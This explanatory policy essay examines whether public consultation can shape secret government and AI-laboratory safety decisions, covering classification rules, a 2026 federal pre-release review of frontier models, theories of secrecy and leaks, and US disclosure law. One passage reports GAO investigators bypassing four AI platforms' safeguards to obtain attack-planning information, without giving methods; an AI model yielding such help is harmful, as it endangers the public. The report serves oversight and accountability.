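# Whether Public Consultation Can Shape Secret Government and AI Laboratory Safety Decisions

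## What is kept secret, and what counts as consultation

Public consultation means asking people outside a government or organisation for their views before it makes a decision. It has a long history in planning and environmental policy, where anyone can usually read the evidence. It is harder to consult the public about the safety of advanced AI, because the decision-makers keep much of the evidence and some of the rules confidential.

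When a developer releases a frontier model, meaning an AI model among the most capable at the time, it tests the model and keeps many of the results to itself. In the United States, the government may also examine the model. Under *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, a developer can give federal agencies access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence agency, uses a classified threshold to decide which models are good enough at hacking to qualify.

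The scheme is voluntary and creates no licence, so the company formally makes the final decision, but in practice the government has had more say. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the first eight weeks after the order included a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export-control order and a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the government had worked closely with OpenAI before that model's debut on 9 July. Outsiders who thought GPT-5.6 should have been released earlier or later had neither the full test results nor a published threshold to compare them with.

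### Two sources of secrecy

Classified information is information that a government restricts by law because its release could harm national security. The US rules date from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with written authority can classify information. They must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do, and the information must fall into one of eight categories, including weapons of mass destruction and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" that bear on national security. The information must also belong to the government, be produced by or for it, or be under its control. An AI laboratory's private test results, stored on its own servers, would not normally meet this last condition, but the NSA's results on the same model would.

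The official who classifies a record sets a date or event for its release, by default within ten years and at most 25. Records of lasting historical value are declassified automatically at 25 years unless an exemption applies, and some exemptions run to 50 or 75 years. These limits are a safeguard for historians, but a file that opens in 2036 can't help somebody contesting a model release this year.

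People can challenge a classification sooner in a few ways. Those with authorised access can dispute it from inside, and agencies must protect them from retribution. Members of the public can request a declassification review, though not of material from the sitting president's own staff, and can appeal a refusal to a panel of senior officials whose decisions the president may change. They can also sue under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives anyone a right to federal agency records, subject to nine exemptions. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. They may release properly classified information when the public interest outweighs the damage, but this is discretionary and gives nobody a right to sue. An agency may even classify a document after someone has requested it, provided a senior official directs the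 decision document by document.

The other source of secrecy is commercial. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that a company keeps confidential and the law protects. The company needs no official's approval to keep it secret and sets no expiry date. Protection lasts as long as the information stays secret and valuable and the company takes reasonable steps to protect it. Outsiders have no review panel to appeal to. A court or a regulator with the right powers can compel disclosure, and a rival can discover the information independently, but otherwise the company decides whether to disclose it. Its managers can publish the company's secrets whenever they choose, while a junior official cannot publish a classified file, so there is some reason to expect public pressure to work faster on a laboratory than on an intelligence agency.

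Both kinds of secrecy can apply to the same record. In September 2026 the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for records about the federal review of AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government withheld 28 messages that told AI laboratories which trusted partners could see a model early. It claimed both national security and commercial confidentiality, the latter because the partners' names came from the companies' customer lists. A requester has to defeat every claim to get such a record.

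### Secret facts, secret rules and unknown secrets

What exactly is secret makes a large difference. Export controls on encryption are the standard example of a public rule based on secret facts. De Mooy points out that the US government published the key lengths at which controls applied but kept its assessment methods classified. A firm could check whether the rule covered its product, and critics could argue that the threshold was too low or too high.

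When a rule is secret, a developer or critic can argue that a threshold should exist or should be public, but cannot argue that the particular threshold chosen is wrong. De Mooy proposes applying the encryption model to AI. A public screen would tell developers whether they face review, and the tests behind that screen would be classified. Her proposal assumes that officials can describe a dangerous capability in public without helping anyone acquire it. That seems plausible for a general description such as "finds and exploits unknown software flaws unaided", but much less so for a detailed list of test tasks.

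Sometimes the public does not even know that a secret exists. When the existence of a record is itself classified, the 2009 order lets an agency refuse to confirm or deny that it has one. People cannot comment on a programme they have never heard of, and they can ask about it only if an insider, an overseer or an accident reveals that it exists.

### Evaluations, thresholds and safety cases

AI safety decisions rest on three kinds of document or number, and each can be open or closed independently of the others.

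A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditing arm of the US Congress, bypassed the safeguards of four widely used AI platforms and within 12 hours obtained usable information from each for planning an attack. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that the GAO published its conclusions in November but withheld the prompts and methods. The GAO also agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to compare the platforms.

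A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a developer or government must act. For example, a laboratory might commit to hold back any model that can break into a company network without human help.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a developer might argue that a model is safe enough to sell to the public because it failed most tests of hacking skill and a filter blocks the requests on which the model succeeded.

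Readers who know the threshold can still argue about how much risk is acceptable, even if they haven't seen the evaluation. If they have only the evaluation, they can argue about the danger but don't know what would happen as a result.

### Formal and informal consultation

Formal consultation is a procedure in which a decision-maker asks for views before deciding. Informal consultation is anything the public does to influence a decision outside such a procedure, such as a boycott. This stretches the usual meaning of "consultation" a little, but a single term for all uninvited influence is useful.

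| Mechanism | What happens | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Comment period | An agency publishes questions or a draft and takes written replies until a deadline | Before a general rule is final |
| Hearing | Legislators or officials question witnesses, sometimes in closed session | Before a rule, or after something has gone wrong |
| Advisory committee | Appointed outsiders study a problem and send recommendations | During drafting, and sometimes during review of a case |
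| Citizens' panel | Ordinary people, often picked by lot, hear evidence and recommend | Early, while the question is still general |
| Referendum | Voters accept or reject a proposal | At the last step of a law or ban |
| Leak | An insider passes on confidential material | At any point, including before anyone outside knows of a decision |
| Press report | Journalists publish what they have found or received | Soon after a leak, a document release or an incident |
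| Open letter | Signatories make a public demand | Once the issue is known, ideally before the decision |
| Resignation | An insider leaves, with or without giving reasons | Usually after losing an internal argument |
| Boycott | Customers or workers refuse to deal with an organisation | After a decision, to reverse it or deter the next one |

Formal consultation mostly deals with general rules. In 2023 the Commerce Department requested comment on how to make AI systems accountable. *Who's Tackling Classified AI?* (Deeks, 2023) calls this a first step towards asking the public how it wants the government to protect it from AI's risks. The paper's more ambitious model is vTaiwan, a Taiwanese process that combines online and face-to-face discussion. To settle how UberX could operate in Taiwan, participants posted short statements in the program Pol.is and voted on each other's. They could not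 reply to one another, which limited trolling. The program mapped where voters agreed, and people redrafted statements to win support across the divides. Professional facilitators then took the results into meetings with the affected groups, aiming for a consensus to put before the legislature. The process was used for a dispute between taxi drivers and a company whose business was publicly visible.

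Referendums can affect AI indirectly. Bot Mutiny notes that Alhambra, California, put a ban on data centres on its ballot for 3 November 2026. Voters there could judge whether to allow data centres in their town without knowing anything confidential about the models run in them.

Time limits alone nearly rule out formal consultation on a particular release. Federal comment periods commonly run for 30 to 60 days, and the government review of a frontier model lasts at most 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft of the order. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, welcomed the cut because it let laboratories take part without delaying releases. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes him: "In the AI race, every day counts." A comment period on one model would use up the time saved by the cut. The informal mechanisms need no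 set period, so most attempts to affect a single release use them.

Some consultation is real but not public. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave the administration feedback on a draft of the federal review scheme, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Deeks proposes something similar inside government. Officials with security clearances would learn what AI can do, discuss realistic hypothetical uses, and look for consensus with a tool like Pol.is. She acknowledges the objection that this asks insiders to oversee themselves, but answers that diplomats, spies and government lawyers disagree with one another more than outsiders suppose. Even if she is right, they share an employer, and the people whom a classified system might harm are left out. Such exercises can improve a secret decision, but they don't show that the public influenced it.

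### Four levels of effect

A public intervention can have four results, and people who say that consultation "worked" often have different ones in mind.

Attention is the weakest form of influence, because officials, executives or the press take up the issue but nothing else has to change. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the GAO tests, responded to them by promising an early hearing on AI risks.

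Disclosure means that outsiders learn something the decision-maker had withheld, through either an official release or a leak. In August 2026, unnamed sources made a modest disclosure, published in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), that the White House had encouraged companies to submit near-final models rather than early versions. Under the 2009 rules, classified material stays classified after a leak, so officials can still refuse to discuss it once it has been published.

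A change to a general rule affects how a government or company treats a whole class of cases. Examples include a new law, a different threshold, or a promise to publish certain tests.

A change to a particular decision affects one outcome, as when a laboratory delays a model, restricts who can use it, or releases it after planning not to.

One of these can happen without the others. For example, a company may quietly drop a product after complaints without disclosing anything, and a legislature may write a new rule that leaves unchanged the case that caused the outcry.

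### Crediting a change to the public

Things change after public protest for all sorts of reasons. Three checks help to separate influence from coincidence.

The first evidence that an intervention changed a decision is the order of events. The intervention has to come before insiders made up their minds, which may be weeks before they announced the decision. The second is the reason the decision-maker gave. This is useful evidence, but leaders like to seem responsive when a change is popular and unmoved when it looks like surrender. The third consideration is whether something else could have produced the same result, such as a lawsuit, a technical fault, a competitor's launch or private lobbying.

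The 2026 order shows how much the last check can matter. In late May the White House cancelled the signing of a nearly identical draft. A member of the public who had spent that month arguing against the draft would pass the first check. Their argument might even have matched President Trump's stated reason, that he did not want a "blocker" on the US lead over China. But *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks just before the cancellation. Their campaign is much more likely to have caused the cancellation than that person's argument.

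Secrecy weakens all three checks. Without the drafts nobody can compare the text before and after, and the true reason may itself be confidential.

An invented case illustrates the checks. A laboratory plans to release a model on 1 June. On 10 May a newspaper prints leaked notes in which testers describe the model helping them with a step in growing a dangerous virus. Four days later 300 biologists sign an open letter asking for a delay. On 20 May the laboratory moves the release to July, saying it wants to repeat some tests. In September it promises to publish a summary of its biological tests before every future release, and says the letter prompted this promise.

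The letter is evidence of attention, and the leak was itself a disclosure. The letter may have made the delay easier to agree to, but nobody can fairly claim more than that. A former employee reveals that the head of testing had asked for the repeat on 6 May, before the leak, and that a government reviewer had separately requested more time. Without that information, an observer using the same checks would have credited the biologists with the delay, since it came six days after the letter and the stated reason is compatible with the letter having caused it. The September promise is a better candidate for a changed general rule, because it came after the letter, the laboratory gave the letter as its reason, and in this story no regulator or customer had asked for anything of the kind.

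## Arguments about whether a public can influence what it cannot see

Modern philosophical debate about secret government usually starts from "Democratic Secrecy", a 1999 article by the political theorist Dennis Thompson, which sets out a dilemma. Some policies fail if officials disclose them. A plan to arrest a spy, for example, won't work if the spy learns of it beforehand. But if officials keep a policy secret, citizens can't hold them to account for it.

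Thompson thought that the conflict over secrecy "arises within the idea of the democratic process itself", rather than between democracy and security (quoted in Rahul Sagar's *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, 2007). Voters want to know what officials are doing, but they also want those officials to catch spies. Officials can't resolve this by asking the public's permission for each secret, because asking would reveal it. According to Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* (2010), Thompson called this the "Heisenberg uncertainty principle", after the rule in physics that measuring a particle disturbs it.

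The Blog of the APA (2026), run by the American Philosophical Association, points out that secrecy prevents people from judging officials, because they don't know what the officials did or why, and from taking part in making the policies they live under.

### Kant's test and second-order publicity

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed a test for political acts that affect other people's rights. Such an act is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with everybody knowing it. One of Kant's examples is a large state that intends to annex a small neighbour whose land divides its territory. The large state can't announce this principle, because the other small states would unite against it.

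The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) stresses the limits of the publicity test. A maxim that passes may still be unjust, and the test doesn't require anyone to publish anything. The result also depends on how the maxim is worded. "The police will raid the local mafia on Tuesday" fails because the mafiosi would stay away, while "The police may surprise criminals" passes. The test can therefore forbid ordinary police work if the wording is specific enough, or hardly anything if it is vague enough. A state too strong to resist could also pass the test, since it could announce an annexation and still succeed.

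The philosopher David Luban suggested revising the publicity test so that defeat by publicity counts against a policy only if the people defeating it would have, at least in part, good moral grounds. Small states resisting conquest have such grounds, unlike mafiosi dodging arrest. This helps, but somebody has to decide what counts as a good moral ground before applying the test, and making that decision was most of the test's purpose.

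To address the problem of wording, Amy Gutmann and Thompson proposed in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996) that officials be allowed to keep the details of a policy secret, but not the policy itself or the fact that it has secret details. Citizens should be able to decide in advance whether the policy is justified, and to review the details afterwards. A government that wanted secret prisons would need public approval for having them, but would not have to discuss any particular prison. This is second-order publicity, meaning open debate about what officials may keep secret and under what rules.

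The American scheme for reviewing frontier models partly meets this standard because anyone can object to the NSA's role or to the secrecy of its threshold. But private feedback from AI companies on the draft was a poor substitute for letting citizens judge the policy in advance.

Second-order publicity works only if people know roughly what kinds of secrets exist. Pozen, a law professor, calls a secret shallow when the public knows that officials are withholding something, and deep when a small group of similar officials conceals that the secret exists at all. Most secrets fall in between. He measures depth by how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and when they learn it.

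His main example is a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If only the agency's leaders and a few White House officials know, the secret is very deep. Telling a handful of Justice Department lawyers adds few people to those who know, but it may well change the outcome, because their job is to enforce the law and the law forbids assassination. So a secret can become shallower in a way that matters while the public still knows nothing.

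Pozen thinks voters can reasonably authorise shallow secrets, because they can agree in advance on what officials may hide and judge the results later. He doubts that they can authorise deep secrets at all, since nobody can meaningfully consent to actions they will have no means of learning about. He compares authorising deep secrets to voting to give up the right to vote.

Freedom of information laws don't help much with deep secrets, because a requester has to describe the records she wants. Pozen prefers requiring the government to report without being asked. Congress could require the executive to disclose the types of secret activity it undertakes and the legal authority it claims, but not the targets or methods. Departments could keep a register of the documents they produce, as Sweden's do, even if outsiders could not read every document on it.

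Critics have attacked this from the side of openness. The National Security Archive's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010) found Pozen's conclusion "very troubling for freedom of information advocates", since his remedies leave so much undisclosed. Jenny-Brooke Condon, in the Washington University Law Review, draws attention to shallow secrets that conceal illegal conduct. Her point belongs alongside Pozen's, because knowing that a file exists tells nobody whether its contents are lawful.­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­

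### Sagar's objection and the replies to it

Sagar, a political theorist, thinks second-order publicity gives the public much less than it appears to. He argues in the 2007 article, and later in his book *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), that the official checks on secrecy all end up relying on the people they are supposed to check.

Only the executive has the information to judge how much harm a disclosure would do. Even discussing the reasons for a secret may reveal too much, so the executive also decides how much discussion is safe. Sagar compares this to asking a suspect to provide the evidence. His example is the US intelligence budget, whose size officials repeatedly refused to disclose. William Colby, a former director of central intelligence, told Congress that disclosing a single figure would start a debate about what it included and why it had changed, and that the agencies would soon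 be describing their activities.

The example is out of date. In 2007, the year of Sagar's article, Congress passed the Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act, which required the director of national intelligence to publish a yearly total. The executive controlled the information, but Congress could force it to release some of it when legislators cared enough.

Legislators and judges can also inspect secrets on the public's behalf. Sagar answers that they see only what the agencies show them. Most members of the Senate Intelligence Committee learned of President Bush's warrantless wiretapping from the news, and Senator Ron Wyden used to joke about how little he knew as a member. Judges can review classified records themselves in FOIA cases, but they usually defer to officials' predictions that disclosure would cause harm.

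Better access would not remove Sagar's deeper worry. If members of a secret committee could each go public when they disagreed, the committee could keep no secrets, so they have to settle disputes by something like a majority vote. The majority may cover for the president if it comes from his party, or use secrets against him if it comes from the other. Citizens can't tell whether either is happening, so they have no good reason to believe the committee is doing its job well, even if it is.

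Waiting to disclose a secret until it is harmless doesn't solve the problem either. The executive decides when it is harmless, and by then the damage has happened and officials may have destroyed the records, as they did in the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s.

The remaining option is leaks. According to the Claremont Review of Books, Sagar's book treats leaking as an effective and credible way to police the executive, but one whose illegality undermines its legitimacy. A leaker decides alone what the public should learn. Voters can't remove her, and if she stays anonymous, they can't examine her motives.

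Pozen's work contains a partial reply to Sagar, who tends to write about the executive as one actor when it is a large collection of offices with different jobs and loyalties. Where public debate is impossible, Pozen would have the executive consult Congress, or if that is impossible too, another agency, or at least more people within the same agency. This doesn't prove to citizens that the overseers are honest, but it does make it harder for a few like-minded people to control everything the overseers know.

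Another reply draws on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears surveillance cases in secret. Congress required the executive to review the court's important opinions for declassification. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, says that the released opinions were often redacted, but that the public still learned from them how some programmes worked and whether agencies had obeyed the rules. Officials chose the redactions, so Sagar's objection applies to what they removed, but the public knew much more than before.

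Sagar also asks for more than influence requires. He wants citizens to have a sound basis for trusting their overseers, but they can change what officials do without one. Sagar himself accepts that public controversy has sometimes forced an executive to cooperate with investigators, citing the Iran-Contra investigation and Britain's Scott Inquiry into arms exports to Iraq. His objection succeeds against the claim that citizens can know oversight works, but it is much weaker against the claim that they can sometimes affect a secret decision.

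### Why governments tolerate leaks

Pozen's "The Leaky Leviathan" (2013) begins from the fact that the US government hardly ever punishes leakers, which is surprising if leaks are illegal and leakers answer to nobody. Agencies reported only a small fraction of leaks to the Justice Department, which seldom subpoenaed reporters and almost never brought indictments.

The usual explanation for why so few leakers are punished is that they are hard to catch. Pozen thinks senior officials also benefit from leaving them alone. He distinguishes true leaks, which nobody authorised, from "plants", which officials authorise, and "pleaks", which have partial or unclear authorisation. Plants let a government explain a covert programme, such as drone strikes, without the diplomatic trouble of admitting to it. He argues that if the government punished every true leak, observers would conclude that any unpunished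 disclosure was official, and plants would no longer serve this purpose.

Sagar (2013), replying in the Harvard Law Review Forum, doubts that this disguise is very useful, because experienced observers can usually guess the source of a disclosure by asking whom it helps. He gives more weight to constraints on pursuing leaks, and compares the Justice Department to a guard dog that has learned its owner will kick it for biting trespassers. If the department issued subpoenas routinely, leakers would go to foreign publishers, as Edward Snowden did when he took NSA documents to the Guardian. Presidents who pursue reporters also face an angry press and a public that distrusts secrecy.

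If Sagar is right, secrets keep coming out partly because the public dislikes leak prosecutions, so public opinion affects secret government even when nobody is discussing a particular secret. If Pozen is right, much of what looks like exposure is the government choosing what people hear. Both could be true of different leaks. Readers of the Axios story about near-final models could not be sure which kind of leak they were reading.

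### Influence by anticipation

A public can influence a secret decision without ever learning of it, provided the official thinks that people might find out. Suppose that an official gains B from a secret policy, would lose C if it came out, and puts the chance of exposure at q. She goes ahead if

B > q × C

In an invented example, B is 10 and C is 50. If q is 0.1, her expected loss is 5, which is less than B, so she goes ahead. If q is 0.3, her expected loss is 15, and she drops the policy. She switches when q passes B divided by C, which is 0.2 here.

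A remark by Luban, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, connects the inequality to Kant's test. Luban says that the best way to get policies that could withstand publicity is to make publicity more likely. An official who only has to imagine an audience can imagine a sympathetic one, but she has less freedom to do so if a real audience may see the policy.

Public debate can also raise C. With no agreed standard, an exposed official can say that the rules were unclear and her case was exceptional, and many people will believe her. If the government has publicly promised never to do what she did, exposure shows that she broke the promise. Suppose this raises C from 50 to 120. A 0.1 chance of exposure then carries an expected loss of 12 instead of 5, and the official who would have gone ahead for a gain of 10 no longer does. People who knew nothing about her policy have stopped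 it by debating a general rule. This is probably the best theoretical argument that second-order publicity can affect particular decisions.

However, the official partly controls q, because she can tell fewer people or stop writing things down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that civil servants who know citizens can request their documents may move sensitive discussions from paper to conversation. Pozen likewise warns that checks which depend on outsiders' requests may push officials towards deeper secrecy.

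Suppose that extra concealment cuts q from 0.3 to 0.1 but takes the official more effort and time, and that the policy is now worth more to her, with B at 30. She compares her expected loss with and without the extra concealment, and goes ahead with the policy if the smaller loss is below 30.

| Loss if exposed (C) | Cost of concealment | Expected loss without it | Expected loss with it | What she does |
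|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 | 15 | 17 | Goes ahead without extra concealment |
| 80 | 12 | 24 | 20 | Goes ahead and hides it better |
| 120 | 12 | 36 | 24 | Goes ahead and hides it better |
| 120 | 20 | 36 | 32 | Drops the policy |

Raising C from 50 to 80 leaves the policy in place and makes the public less likely to hear about it. Even at 120, the tougher standard does not change the policy by itself. It works once officials have more to lose by concealing the policy, and a legal duty to report can have that effect because, as Pozen points out, an official who hides something she had to report breaks the law. With these numbers, public outrage has much more effect when combined with reporting rules than it has alone.

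C measures what the public would punish, which may differ a lot from what is harmful. An official may abandon a sound policy because it would look bad in the press, or go ahead with a dangerous one because voters would like it. Officials may also worry little about C if they expect to retire before the public finds out. Pozen notes that the Washington Post revealed the CIA's secret prisons in 2005, perhaps four years after the agency set them up.

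Anticipation is also very hard to detect. When an official drops a policy without announcing it or giving a reason, outsiders can't check whether public opinion influenced the decision.

The value of q depends on who can raise the alarm. In 1984, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two styles of congressional oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for violations by examining a sample of an agency's work. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups the means to examine decisions and complain, then respond to the complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress seemed to neglect oversight only because it preferred fire alarms, which take less of legislators' time and direct them to problems that voters care about.

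Fire-alarm oversight depends on somebody noticing a problem and reporting it. A factory owner knows when an inspector has treated her unfairly, but a person under secret surveillance generally doesn't know there is anything to complain about. Only insiders and the people they talk to can raise the alarm about a deep secret. Police-patrol oversight therefore matters more for secret programmes than for ordinary ones, although Sagar's doubts about overseers fully apply to it.

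Jack Goldsmith, who headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel under President George W. Bush, was more hopeful in *Power and Constraint* (2012). He argued that reporters, human-rights lawyers, judges, inspectors general and members of Congress had together constrained the presidency after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and forced real changes to its counterterrorism policies. Each group used what the others discovered, as when a news story prompted a lawsuit that produced documents. If he is right, looking at each check separately understates q, because a small disclosure can lead to larger ones.

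The process still cannot begin until a first disclosure, which may come late. Goldsmith's own earlier memoir, which Pozen quotes, describes senior officials who treated surveillance law as an obstacle and "blew through" it in secret, relying on closely guarded legal opinions. The consequences they expected from exposure were evidently not serious enough to deter them.

### The double black box

AI may weaken these checks further. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, the law professor who proposed a Pol.is exercise for officials with security clearances, argues that national security agencies are adding opaque AI systems to decisions that classification already hides from outsiders. She explains in Just Security that the officials themselves often can't see why an AI system made the recommendation they are acting on.

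The Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from Deeks's book, describes how algorithms can be opaque even to people with full access to the secrets. A government lawyer can't question an algorithm about its reasons as she could a human analyst, and she may be unable to find out what data a contractor used to train it or whether the government obtained that data lawfully. When something goes wrong, the fault may lie with the agency, the contractor, the engineers or the operator. Because outsiders already struggle to learn whether the CIA or the Defense Department carried out a particular drone strike, Deeks expects this added uncertainty to create a "double unaccountability" problem.

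AI could lower both q and C in the inequality. Exposure becomes less likely if insiders don't recognise an error, and less damaging if nobody can tell whose error it was. The excerpt also suggests that AI, at least at first sight, weakens leaks as a check. This seems plausible, because a leaked model may not contain reasons for a decision that a reporter could read, as a leaked memo does.

Deeks mostly proposes adapting existing oversight mechanisms. She wants a statute to govern high-risk national security AI, with reports to Congress like those for covert action, a ban on AI in nuclear command and control, a joint congressional committee with permanent expert staff, and an independent oversight board. She also calls on the executive for "radical transparency" about how it intends to use AI, which amounts to second-order publicity.

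Patel, who works on national security at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, supports much of this but doubts that the covert-action model fits. Reports to Congress make sense for separate events, such as an arms shipment or a raid. An AI system that supports battlefield command may run continuously, and Congress would have to decide which of its many outputs warrant a report. Legislators might also lack the expertise to understand the reports. She thinks agencies could satisfy radical transparency with boilerplate. She would add specific duties, such as declassification reviews for surveillance-court opinions on AI and public summaries of the inventories of high-impact systems that a 2024 presidential memorandum told agencies to compile.

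Deeks also looks to allied governments, American states and technology companies to restrain the executive, and she argues that the public can act through the companies. People can object to an ordinary AI product even if they know nothing about its classified counterpart. If enough people object, companies such as Google or OpenAI may build something different, which would affect what national security agencies can buy.

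Patel finds it hard to believe that the companies will act as a check, because they have pressed for military and intelligence use of AI while warning that regulation would hamper innovation. That is a good reason not to expect them to defend the public out of principle. It doesn't quite defeat Deeks's point about products, which depends only on companies wanting customers. But that incentive fails to protect the public when an agency buys from a contractor that sells nothing to the public, or pays a company to build a separate version of its product.

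Patel mentions that the book describes two occasions when public pushback changed an agency's plans for AI, so such influence is at least possible, but two cases can't establish how often it happens. Nobody outside government can count the secret plans that went ahead unnoticed or the ones that officials dropped for fear of a scandal, and the cases that become public are those where secrecy failed. Sagar raised a similar objection to Pozen's favourable view of leaks, arguing that outsiders can't add up the benefits and harms when much of the harm stays secret. The theory identifies several ways for a public to influence what it can't see, but estimating q and C for real governments and companies requires evidence.

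## What the law requires when the subject is secret

Legal rights to see records help people discover bad decisions, and rights to comment give them a say before officials decide. The United States, Britain and the European Union grant some rights of both kinds, with exceptions for secrets. Some exceptions protect only the secret information, while others remove the whole subject from public consultation.

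### Commenting on American rules

Since 1946 the Administrative Procedure Act has required federal agencies to publish a proposed rule, accept written comments, consider them, and explain the final rule. This is called notice-and-comment rulemaking. A court can strike down a rule if the agency skipped a step or ignored a significant objection, so officials have a good reason to read the comments.

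Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act, as published by the National Archives, sets out the procedure for public comment on proposed rules. It does not apply to the extent that a rule involves "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States". This exception depends on the rule's subject, so an agency may be able to skip public comment even when nothing in the rule is classified. Some appeals courts have limited the foreign affairs exception to cases where public rulemaking would have undesirable international consequences.

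The military and foreign affairs exception is still law, although the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, called its breadth "unwarranted" in a 1973 recommendation. ACUS pointed out that even without the exception, agencies could skip public comment when it was impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The criticism seems right, since an agency with a real secret would still have a way to protect it.

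The federal government's *Reg Map*, a guide to the rulemaking process, lists other exceptions, including contracts and general statements of policy. A policy statement is a nonbinding announcement of how an agency intends to use its discretion. An agency could probably avoid a comment period by publishing a capability threshold as guidance, though a court might object if officials then treated the guidance as binding.

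The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 goes further, exempting decisions made under it from notice and comment and from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on court review. The Commerce Department often invites comments on export rules anyway.

The 2026 order on frontier models needed no comment period because the president is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, as the Supreme Court held in 1992. The NSA could argue that its threshold is also exempt because it concerns a military function. Even without these exceptions, the Act's comment requirement, section 553, covers only rules. A decision about one company's model would normally count as an individual case, on which the public has no general right to comment.

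### Advisory committees

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when the government sets up or uses a group that includes outsiders to get collective advice. The group must have a balanced membership, announce its meetings, open them to the public and accept written statements.

An agency head can close all or part of a meeting by giving written reasons. The permitted grounds include classified information and trade secrets, which would cover much of a meeting about a frontier model's test results. The committee must still publish a yearly summary of its work. The Act completely exempts the CIA's committees and groups made up only of federal employees.

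The Act also does not cover ordinary lobbying. Officials who meet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google separately to hear each company's opinion have not created an advisory committee, but the Act might apply if they asked the three companies to negotiate a joint recommendation.

### Getting the records

FOIA covers only existing records and doesn't require officials to ask for anyone's views. Four of its exemptions matter most for AI safety.

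| Exemption | What an agency may withhold | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified information | The NSA's threshold for hacking ability |
| 3 | Information that another statute protects | Details of the NSA's activities |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential business information from outside the government | A laboratory's test results |
| 5 | Internal documents that would be privileged in a lawsuit | An official's advice on whether a model needs more safeguards |

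Under Exemption 1, a judge can ask whether the executive order on secrecy permits the classification and whether officials followed the order. Exemption 3 can be harder to challenge. The National Security Agency Act of 1959 protects information about the agency's functions and activities, classified or not, and the NSA doesn't have to show that disclosure would cause harm.

Exemption 4 became easier to use in 2019, when the Supreme Court decided *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A South Dakota newspaper wanted to know how much each shop had received from the food-stamp programme. Lower courts had generally required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Court dropped this requirement and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Evaluations that an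 AI laboratory shares with the government under a confidentiality agreement closely fit that description.

Exemption 5 protects frank advice officials give one another before a decision. Outsiders who want to influence the decision need to see that advice before the decision is made, when the exemption is strongest. The protection can last 25 years, but it ends sooner if the agency adopts the advice as its official position.

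When part of a document is secret, an agency must still release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. Nobody outside the agency can check whether it has done so without knowing what the document contains, so in 1973 a federal appeal court devised a partial remedy in *Vaughn v. Rosen*. Robert Vaughn, a law professor, had requested government reports on how agencies managed their staff. The court required the government to itemise what it was withholding and match each item to an exemption. Lawyers call this list a Vaughn index.

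A requester can use the index to decide what to dispute, and a judge can then inspect the documents privately. But agencies usually produce one only after someone sues, as Protect Democracy did over the AI review framework. If an agency refuses to confirm or deny that a record exists, it produces no index.

### A review nobody outside could see

In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the government can have a duty to study a danger when it may keep the study secret. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement on any major action that would significantly affect the environment, and to release it to the public, subject to the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA).

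The Navy had decided to move ammunition and weapons from several sites on the Hawaiian island of Oahu to its West Loch depot, where it would build 48 earth-covered storage magazines. Instead of an impact statement, it prepared a shorter assessment, in which it concluded that construction would have no significant effect. Both sides in the case accepted that the magazines could hold nuclear weapons, but Navy regulations forbade anyone to say whether they did.

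In March 1978 a group of campaigners sued to stop construction until the Navy wrote a full statement. According to the opinion on FindLaw, they complained mainly that the assessment ignored the extra risk of a nuclear accident from three nearby air facilities and the effects of radiation on the surrounding population. That year the Navy wrote a general study of the hazards of storing and moving nuclear weapons. It found no significant danger but did not mention any particular site.

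The trial judge ruled for the Navy. The federal appeal court reversed that ruling in *Catholic Action of Haw./Peace Educ. Project v. Brown* (1980), published in Environmental Law Reporter, and ordered a statement that would disclose the environmental consequences without revealing classified information. The Navy could describe the effects of storing nuclear weapons at West Loch hypothetically, without admitting that it intended to store them there.

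The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that ruling. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for seven justices, said the lower court had invented this "hypothetical" statement. Congress had made disclosure under NEPA subject to FOIA, and FOIA's Exemption 1 covered information about the storage of nuclear weapons. FOIA also gives people access to existing documents but doesn't require agencies to write new ones.

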